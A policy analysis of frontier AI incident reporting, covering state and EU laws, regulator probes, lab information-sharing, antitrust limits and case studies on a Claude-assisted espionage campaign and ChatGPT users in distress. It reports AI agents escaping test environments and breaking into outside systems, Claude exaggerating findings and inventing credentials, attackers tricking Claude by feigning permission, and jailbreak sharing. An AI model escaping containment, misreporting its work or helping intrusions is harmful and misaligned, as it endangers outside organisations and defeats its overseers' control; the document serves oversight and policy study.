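Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, with the auditor sending a summary directly to the attorney general. A State Assembly committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

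In Illinois, the company hires and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials request the report, the company can still apply the permitted redactions.

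In Illinois, an auditor chosen by the company can therefore read things that the state cannot. In Europe, the regulator receives the full Model Report. The Illinois approach lets fewer people see the company's secrets and allows the state to rely on outside expertise, but officials who doubt the auditor's judgement cannot easily check it. The Illinois law does exempt unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain one some other way.

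The rule on redactions is in the section of the law that the auditor must check, so the auditor can report that a company blacked out a passage without a good reason. Because the duty to report incidents is in a different section, the auditor would examine it only indirectly, for example by checking whether the company followed its own published incident-handling procedures.

### The laws compared

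| Law | Fact | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Technical description of a model | Downstream providers; AI Office and national authorities on request | Ready when the model goes on the market | Article 78 of the AI Act | Nothing required from the form |
| EU Code | Model Report, including how people have used the model | AI Office, unredacted | When the model goes on the market, then usually every six months for the most capable models | Article 78 | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
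| EU Code | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Article 78 | Nothing specified |
| All three states | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public | Summaries with each new model; framework changes within 30 days | Redactions, with reasons | The documents themselves |
| All three states | Summaries of risk assessments about internal use | State agency | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Limited to certain staff; exempt from public records laws | Nothing specified |
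| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Exempt from public records law | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Exempt from public records law | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Exempt from public records law | Anonymised annual report by 2029 |
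| Illinois | Annual audit report | The company in full; the agency and attorney general with redactions | 30 days after the company receives it | Unredacted copies exempt from public records law | A summary and the redacted report |

Congress has passed no equivalent. In early December 2026, three major proposals were pending, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

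### Reports from people outside management

Nearly all the facts in the table come from the company itself, which is a weakness if the company is careless or dishonest. The laws partly address this by letting other people report. Under the European Code, a company tells users, customers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to it or to the authorities. It must also search for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. All three American states accept reports from the public, but officials have to review only those that developers send.

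Employees are likely to know more than the public does. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing certain staff who report to the authorities a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In Illinois, this protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a product had stopped keeping logs would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The chairs of the European drafting group thought existing EU protections also left gaps and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

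### What regulators have demanded

Reporting laws specify in advance which facts companies must disclose, but an investigator can ask for others. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

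Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

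No reporting law clearly required the companies to disclose these incidents, which the Commission is investigating. The state laws would cover such a break-in only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The European Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing.

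Investigations can reveal much more than routine reports because investigators can obtain internal messages, drafts and the records behind a published figure. But they usually start after something has gone wrong, and the public may learn very little unless the case ends in a published complaint, settlement or decision.

An investigation into deceptive practices also gives companies an incentive to publish vague statements. The FTC can compare a company's public statements with its conduct, so a company that describes its safeguards in detail gives investigators more to test than one that says only that it takes safety seriously. The state laws limit this incentive by requiring frameworks to cover ten specific topics, including how the company responds to incidents and manages risks from internal use. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless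 the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

### Do investigations discourage candour?

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public about the break-ins and now face a possible formal investigation. A rival that had a similar incident and said nothing might have avoided one. Other companies could reasonably conclude that disclosing an incident puts them at greater risk of investigation.

Suppose that disclosing an incident would lead to an investigation that costs the company D, and that it would cost the company K if somebody else revealed the incident later. A company that considered only its own costs would disclose if it thought the chance of exposure was higher than D/K. With invented figures of $20 million for D and $50 million for K, that threshold would be 40%.

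Small fines barely change the threshold. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill has the same limit. Adding $1 million to the cost of exposure lowers the threshold from 40% to about 39%. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that European fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum would be $300 million, which would lower the threshold to about 6%. A regulator could also reduce the cost of coming forward. If investigations cost half as much for companies that reported promptly, the threshold would fall to 20% without any fine.

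There is little direct evidence of how investigations have affected AI companies. The FTC's inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic still disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters that August. But this does not show how a company under less scrutiny would behave, because a company that expects investigators to read its files has less reason to hide what they will find. Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that the fear of regulatory trouble is real, since some companies expected it if they cooperated with law enforcement.

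A legal duty to report answers the objection for the incidents it covers, because a company that stays silent is then breaking the law. But the American thresholds are so high that reporting most incidents will remain voluntary. Fear of investigation will probably discourage reports of near misses the most, because a near miss inside a company may be invisible to everyone else and therefore easy to keep quiet. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's system, the victim may notice and reveal it.

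Current legal protections for reports are fairly weak. Companies that sign the European Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that does not stop the AI Office from opening a case because of a report. The American exemptions keep reports away from journalists and rivals, but the reporting rules do not prevent the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

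American aviation offers a stronger model. Pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for near misses. Extending that protection to incidents that harmed outsiders would be much harder to justify, because the organisations whose systems an agent broke into have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the developer was careless.

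### Can regulators protect and use what they receive?

Another objection to compulsory reporting is that agencies may leak secrets or lack the expertise to use them. The details that make a report useful are often dangerous if leaked, so leaving them out to reduce that risk would also make the report less useful.

An American incident report would do little harm if it leaked, apart from embarrassing the company, because a short and plain statement can leave out the prompt, the victims' names and the design of the safeguard. Those omissions may also leave officials with too little information to judge whether the company has fixed the problem. They would have to ask for more, and the company could refuse unless some other legal power compelled it to answer.

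A final report under the European Code is more useful and more dangerous, because it must include the inputs that led to the incident and any way someone got around the safeguards. In a misuse case, that could amount to instructions for repeating the attack. The Model Report also contains information rivals would want, such as the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months.

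Sharing a dangerous detail with 20 agencies instead of six would raise the chance of a leak from about 6% to about 18%, using the earlier assumption of a 1% risk per recipient. Article 78 requires recipients to use adequate cybersecurity, and the AI Office can specify a secure channel for Model Reports, but confidentiality rules do not stop a determined hacker. The AI Office could reduce the risk by inspecting the most dangerous inputs on the company's premises instead of holding its own copy. The Code's timetable also helps, because the root-cause analysis is not due until after the company has resolved the incident.

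The evidence that regulators lack capacity is stronger than the evidence that they leak confidential information. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of the group that drafted its safety chapter praised the AI Office's technical staff but said the office needed many more. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. Their criticism deserves weight because they had worked closely with the office, although the office may have hired more people since.

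The AI Office's workload could grow quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. If companies each updated one Model Report every six months, the office would receive 20 updates a year from ten companies and 400 from 200. The chairs wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold so that the rules continued to apply only to the most advanced models. This would also help protect secrets, because the office would hold fewer of them.

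The American agencies have different strengths. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency management bodies, which are used to coordinating disaster responses but may have few people who understand how an AI model evaded its monitoring. New York created an office within its financial regulator and will charge large developers for its running costs. The office's funding will therefore grow with its work, but it will still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

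Regulators have at least shown they can follow up on a disclosure, since the Commission was questioning Anthropic and OpenAI within months. But the companies had made those incidents public, so the episode is not evidence that confidential reporting works. California's first annual report may provide some. If it lists no incidents, though, readers will not be able to tell whether there were none, they fell below the reporting threshold or companies failed to report them.

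## What should competing labs tell one another?

None of the three American state laws provides for sharing incident reports with other AI developers. A lab that discovers a new jailbreak therefore decides for itself whether to warn its rivals. Six of the largest AI companies have had an agreement for exchanging such warnings since March 2025.

### What the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the agreement. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

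- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can describe the attackers and their methods, and pass on indicators of compromise.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

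The fraud ring's prompt is a jailbreak, so it belongs in the first category. But the Forum says it meant the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, and fake bank messages are a more ordinary crime. The company would have a better case for sharing the prompt if the same trick also made the model help with a cyberattack.

The agreement has no category for incidents and near misses. If a lab's own agent escapes from a test, the lab could report this as a capability of concern, but the more useful lesson may be that somebody left the test environment connected to the internet. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed similar breakouts,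 often weeks or months after they happened. A prompt private warning would have given other labs a reason to check their own test environments, but the companies have not said whether they gave one.

The Frontier Model Forum explained in May 2026 that members may use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security. These include testing their own models, improving their filters, looking for attackers and preparing for incidents. Members can also create artificial training data, but only to fix known safety gaps.

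Limits on how labs use each other's warnings are sensible but hard to enforce, because a lab cannot see what a rival does with a warning. They work best when the shared information has few other uses. A collection of jailbreaks would not help a rival much in building a more capable model, but an explanation of how a model acquired a new skill could help a lot.

### How strong is the evidence of benefit?

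In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. By May it had called the first year's results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

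All of this evidence comes from the Forum, which the companies run. Neither update gives any numbers, so readers cannot tell how many jailbreaks members shared or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service looks worse than the Forum partly because an inspector general published the service's figures.

The Forum could report how many techniques members shared in a year, how many of them worked on another member's model, and how long the recipients took to fix the problem. Publishing these figures would carry very little risk, because an attacker couldn't learn from them which technique to try. The exchange would clearly be worth having if 30 out of 40 shared jailbreaks worked on another member's model, but if only two did, members could reasonably spend their time on something else.

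Free-riding is probably easier to control in a group of six than in an ISAC with thousands of members, since everyone will notice if one company never contributes. But the published terms don't mention a minimum contribution or any other form of the reciprocity rule, so it isn't clear what the others could do about it.

Labs can also learn about each other's weaknesses by testing each other's products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this a useful precedent but notes that it covered only models already on the market. The advantage of these tests over the Forum's exchange is that both companies published their findings.

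### Copying a model through its answers

By April 2026 competing labs were also cooperating against the unauthorised copying of models through their outputs. The copier sends a model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them, a technique called distillation. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object to rivals doing so without permission.

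Stopping distillation could improve safety, because a copied model may acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its filters or monitoring. If the copier releases the weights, nobody can add those protections to every copy. The US government also treats copying as a security problem. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that a June 2026 national security memorandum covers protecting models from espionage and distillation.

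However, much of the motive for this cooperation is probably commercial. A lab that spends billions of dollars on a model would lose business to a cheap copy even if the copy were safe. A commercial motive doesn't make the cooperation wrong, since banks also share fraud warnings to save money, but the labs shouldn't count every copier they block as a gain for public safety.

What labs tell one another matters more than why they share it. Suppose one lab finds 2,000 accounts that use the same few payment cards and send prompts in the same unusual format. It could describe the format and the technical traces to the other labs, which could then search their own records for them. Each lab would decide what to do about the accounts it found.

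Sharing a list of customers to ban would be much more worrying. A university group that sends a million prompts to measure bias can look a lot like someone copying the model. If one lab bans the group by mistake, the researchers can still study other models, but a shared list could shut them out of every leading model. An agreement not to serve a particular company would also be a boycott, which FS-ISAC forbids its members to organise. Labs that share traces of copying should therefore check their own evidence before they ban anyone, and give the customer a way to appeal.

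### Which facts could help labs collude?

Boycotts are one of several kinds of agreement that can break competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

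Sharing some kinds of information makes collusion much easier, even though companies that share it have not necessarily agreed on anything. Suppose a lab sells 100 subscriptions at $10 each, for $1,000 a month. If it raises the price to $12 and its rival doesn't, it loses 30 customers and its revenue falls to $840. If the rival also raises its price, the lab loses only five customers and its revenue rises to $1,140. The lab will probably leave its price alone unless it knows the rival plans to raise its price too, so labs that tell each other their future prices could cost customers a lot of money.

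Sharing customer lists is risky for a similar reason, because two labs that know each other's customers can quietly avoid competing for them. Sharing release dates could let labs slow down together. But the fraud ring's prompt, like most attack traces, doesn't help anyone set a price or choose a launch date.

The hardest facts to classify are the results of safety tests on unreleased models. A warning that a new model can plan a cyberattack might lead other labs to test their own models for the same ability. But those labs would also learn that a strong competing product is coming, and perhaps roughly when. The lab could reduce this problem by describing the test and the ability but leaving out the model's name, other scores and launch date.

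Labs may also want to act on such a warning together. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett (2023) in which a developer would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would pause similar work when they heard about it. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pauses.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
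| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed to nothing |
| Labs sign a contract to pause when one of them reports a failed test | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Each lab has a contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Still significant, though independent and objective tests would give the labs a better argument for the rule of reason |
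| A law requires the pause | None |

A lab can probably tell its rivals that a model failed a test without much legal risk, but promising to stop if they stop is riskier. Good intentions may not protect the labs. In one of Felstead's examples, two labs agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that they can afford safety research. A court could treat that as ordinary price fixing.

### Is antitrust law really an obstacle?

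People disagree about how much the law prevents useful sharing. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter labs from cooperating. He quotes a 2024 submission to the NTIA in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacle a myth. It relies on a 2014 joint policy statement from the Department of Justice and the FTC, which distinguishes technical information about cyber threats from sensitive business information such as prices and output.

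The Internet Governance Project still treated the 2014 statement as current policy in June 2026. But the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, as Felstead notes, which left companies with less official guidance on other kinds of joint work. Even if the statement stands, it comes from two federal agencies and doesn't bind the state attorneys general and private companies that can also bring antitrust cases. The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is stronger because it is law, but that Act could lapse again on December 11.

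Both also concern cybersecurity, so they might cover a jailbreak but are less likely to cover a warning that scientists can use a model to design a toxin or that a model has begun to hide its mistakes from its developer.

The Forum's history supports a position between the two. Six competitors signed an agreement and exchanged jailbreaks without any special exemption, so the law evidently doesn't forbid such exchanges. But the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections. Large companies can afford that work, but a startup with one lawyer might share nothing.

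Felstead surveys several remedies, including agency guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. One model, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. A similar law for AI safety would let labs defend their cooperation by showing that it did more good than harm.

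Any exemption should be narrow. It could protect warnings about attacks, dangerous capabilities and near misses, while excluding prices, customers, release dates and agreements to limit output. A general exemption for "AI safety cooperation" would encourage companies to describe commercial deals as safety measures. Simple warnings may not require new legislation. The two agencies could issue a statement like the one from 2014, but covering biological misuse and loss of control as well as cyber threats, which would resolve most of the uncertainty with little effort.

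### Channels that run through the US government

The US government has announced several channels of its own since July 2025. They overlap, and most are unfinished or have published few rules.

| Channel | Status | Participants | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Announced in July 2025; no launch date by February 2026 | Companies and government agencies | Threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports about AI systems |
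| GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse | Launched in July 2026 | AI developers, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure | Reports of software flaws go in; priorities and patches come out |
| National security partnership | Due by October 2026 | Frontier AI companies and national security agencies | Threat intelligence and joint testing |
| Super Intelligence Force reporting system | In preparation | AI companies | Early warnings to the government |

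The AI-ISAC would be the closest equivalent to the bodies that banks and hospitals use. The White House announced it in its AI Action Plan and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were trying not to duplicate what companies had already set up. The center does not seem to have launched since.

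The clearinghouse was set up much faster. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced its launch as GOLD EAGLE on July 14. Some news reports that week called it a new "coordination group" of AI developers and essential services.

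If a lab's model finds a flaw in software that hundreds of banks use to process payments, the lab can report it to GOLD EAGLE, which checks whether someone else has found it and how urgent it is. GOLD EAGLE then sends selected reports to VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where coordinators can work with the software's maker on a patch. The banks install the patch, ideally before criminals discover the flaw. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the choice of the university as deliberate. The institute that runs VINCE must be free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so businesses have less reason to fear sharing their secrets with it.

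GOLD EAGLE therefore deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, and only incidentally with how people misuse AI, so the fraud ring's prompt would not obviously belong there. The same executive order asks agencies to design a voluntary process to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Early access could help officials prepare for a new model, but they would not learn from it what happened after the model's release.

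The membership rules are also unclear. Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the government had not said which companies could take part, how long findings would stay inside the group, or whether members could warn their own customers. These questions matter to outsiders because a small bank that isn't a member could run the flawed payment software for weeks while its larger competitors protected themselves. K&L Gates also asks whether sending a report through a university platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. If it doesn't, the 2015 Act's protections for such sharing may not apply.

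The Internet Governance Project cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an alternative to a government clearinghouse. Glasswing gave security teams early access to the Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. This was quicker than going through a central office, but Anthropic chose who received help. The Internet Governance Project also thinks the way Glasswing is run needs to change.

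### Warnings that go only one way

The newest channel is the most closely tied to enforcement. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

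*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, although the first meeting didn't cover any new laws. On November 12, members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Constantin reported that they also considered how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

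Public accounts of the planned system describe labs sending warnings to the government but don't explain whether the government would warn other labs about a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the system will be useful for oversight but will do little to protect people who use a rival's product.

Another difficulty is that Ferguson helps lead the task force that wants early warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI while also chairing the FTC, which has subpoenaed both companies. Unless their reports are protected, a lawyer would probably advise a lab to report as little as possible. FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out of its members' channels so that banks can speak freely. The task force could get a similar effect by keeping the reports away from FTC investigators, or by promising not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it.

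CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, has also had no visible part in the task force, even though it runs the government's existing channels with critical infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

A dispute in June 2026 gives labs another reason to be careful about what they disclose. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, and Anthropic restored access on June 30 after the two reached an agreement. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) writes that Anthropic considered the trigger a jailbreak that worked only in limited circumstances. A lab that expects to lose its main product for more than two weeks may hesitate to report the next jailbreak. But Hersman blames the episode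 partly on the lack of shared facts and established procedures, and regular exchanges might have helped officials judge how serious the jailbreak was before they acted.

Hersman also says labs could learn from the government. A lab can see suspicious questions about a virus but may know nothing about the person asking, while an intelligence agency may know that a group wants a biological weapon but not which chatbot it uses. The agency's information is usually classified, and Hersman says there is no established channel for sharing it for biological threats. The planned national security partnership could provide one. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the June memorandum offers the partnership to "willing" companies, so a lab could decline.

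### Developers outside the group

The Forum's six members don't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Nor do they include Nvidia or the startup Reflection, which both offer open models in the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Blocking a jailbreak at six companies is of limited use if it still works on another company's model of similar ability, because an attacker can use that model instead. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier companies, which is a good reason to decide now what they should receive.

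Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, are harder to help. If the fraud ring's prompt works on a downloaded model, the developer can't change the copies people already have. It can still train the next version to resist the prompt and warn the cloud companies that host the current one, which can add their own filters. Sharing the prompt helps less, and more slowly, than it would with a hosted chatbot, and a leak would do more harm because attackers could keep using the prompt on old copies indefinitely. So it seems sensible to tell these developers about a technique once they have named a small team that will use the information, and to give the hosting companies a tested filter instead of the prompt.

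Some foreign labs may have a legal duty to tell their government what they learn, the same problem Microsoft faced with its security partners. This is a strong reason not to send a Chinese lab a working method for getting an AI model to help with cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to withhold a warning about an accident. If a common way of setting up tests lets agents escape onto the internet, every lab that uses it endangers everyone else, and a description of the fault would be of little use to a hostile government.

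Cooperation against copying makes exchanging warnings more awkward. A lab that thinks American companies are sharing information to block it has little reason to trust their warnings or send any back. It would help to discuss copying and warnings in separate channels, and to exempt urgent warnings from any reciprocity rule.

Sharing a technique with more developers increases the risk of a leak, but the Forum could avoid much of that risk by first testing the technique on an outside developer's public model and contacting the developer only if it works.

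### What a rival does not need

Before sending a fact to a rival, a lab can ask whether it would change what the rival does to protect people. Many facts about deployment would not. For example, a competitor doesn't need to know which hospitals use a chatbot, how much they pay or how fast the business is growing. It can get any usage totals it needs from the figures the lab publishes for everyone.

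Users' conversations should also stay inside the company. A rival needs the fraud ring's prompt to test its own filter, but not the chats that name victims. The lab can rewrite the prompt with invented details and confirm that it still works. It may need to share some information about the criminals' accounts, but a hashed payment identifier will often be enough to find a match and reveals much less than a name and address.

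Labs should withhold some safety information from one another because it is too useful for building products. Suppose a lab discovers that a particular kind of training data makes its model much better at designing proteins, including dangerous ones. Rivals who learned this could remove that data from their own training sets or add more of it. It would be safer to give them a test for the dangerous ability and disclose the training method only to a government laboratory or an auditor. Labs should also not tell rivals how much computing power they assign to automating their own research, because doing so could feed the race that Charnock and colleagues fear.

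It is harder to decide whether a lab should share details of how it monitors its own agents. Other labs can learn from a monitoring failure, and their monitors may have the same weakness, but a misaligned model might also find the description. The lab could explain the failure in a meeting, describe the general weakness and the fix that worked, and leave the exact settings out of the written record.

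## How would three real cases be divided among the audiences?

The fraud ring is an invented example, and real events are messier. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. A few weeks later Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude to break into organisations. In December 2026 both companies disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Each time the companies told the public only part of what they knew, and outsiders objected to what was left out.

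### Case one, the record: an espionage campaign using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published its account on November 13, about two months after the detection.

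Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It also disclosed that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, which slowed the attackers.

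| Fact | Who learned it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a particular organisation was affected | That organisation, where Anthropic thought it appropriate, and the authorities | From September 2025 |
| The suspected sponsor, the rough number and type of targets, and Claude's share of the work | The public | November 13 |
| How the attackers deceived Claude | The public, in outline | November 13 |
| Indicators of compromise | Not the public; Anthropic said it had notified industry partners but not what it gave them | Not disclosed |
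| The full prompts and the activity logs | Not the public | Not disclosed |

Security researchers complained most about the missing indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, thought existing defences would probably catch the group's tools, and he suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged on this point. Another researcher, who blogs as djnn, contrasted the report with government response teams' reports, which normally include indicators. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and reported receiving no answer.

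Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is a far lower rate.

### Case one, analysis

Indicators of compromise easily pass the decision rule, because other targets could have used them to search their own records and nobody could have learned from a leak how to run such a campaign. Secrecy was useful while Anthropic was watching the attackers, but much less useful after it banned their accounts. Anthropic could have sent the indicators to the ISACs of the affected industries in September, and could probably have published them in November.

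The omitted indicators may not have been very useful, though. Anthropic says the attackers mostly used widely available tools. Such tools leave traces like those of many other intruders, and addresses go out of date quickly. If Anthropic omitted the indicators for that reason, it could have said so in one sentence. It could also have published how many it had sent to its partners, and when. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from this, and critics could have judged whether defenders had received any help.

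The full prompts should go to a few peer labs, because the same deception might work on their agents. The public needs only the outline it received. Pretending to have permission is an old trick, so describing it in general terms adds little risk.

An auditor should have checked the claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The percentage depends on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions, and it shaped much of the public discussion. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in it, since the company argued that defenders would need similar AI tools. An auditor with access to the logs might have caught the mistake about requests per second before publication, and could have confirmed or corrected the percentage without revealing any prompts.

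The authorities learned of the case early, but no American law specific to AI required anyone to tell them. The state laws passed since would probably not require it either, because the known harm falls far below their thresholds.

### Case two, the record: ChatGPT users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations showed signs of serious mental health problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, so journalists could work out how many people were affected.

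| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People implied | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the figures do not add up to a total of about three million.

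OpenAI worked with mental health specialists to write detailed descriptions of what each problem looks like in a conversation and how the model should respond. It used these descriptions to measure how often the problems appeared and how well the model responded. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider effort. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that, because such conversations are rare, small changes in method could change the results considerably. When clinicians rated the model's replies, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

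The same post reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, responded the next day in the New York Times. He pointed out that the company had not compared its figures with those from earlier months, so nobody could tell whether the problem was growing. He asked OpenAI to publish such figures regularly, perhaps every quarter, and argued that the public deserved more than the company's word.

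Other outsiders were already asking for information through legal channels. In September the FTC had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI in August. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records.

The system card for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, included test scores for conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but these measure the model's replies, not how many users are in distress. Later estimates by Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate from OpenAI's earlier figures, so they are not an independent check.

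### Case two, analysis

Publishing the percentages was clearly right. They don't help attackers or identify users, and they give doctors, parents and legislators a first idea of the scale. The main harm to OpenAI was to its reputation and perhaps its position in court.

The same reasoning favours publishing the trend Adler asked for, since a trend is no more dangerous to publish than a single figure. OpenAI may not have had comparable measurements for earlier months, and users will have deleted some old conversations, but it could have explained this and committed to a date for the next estimate.

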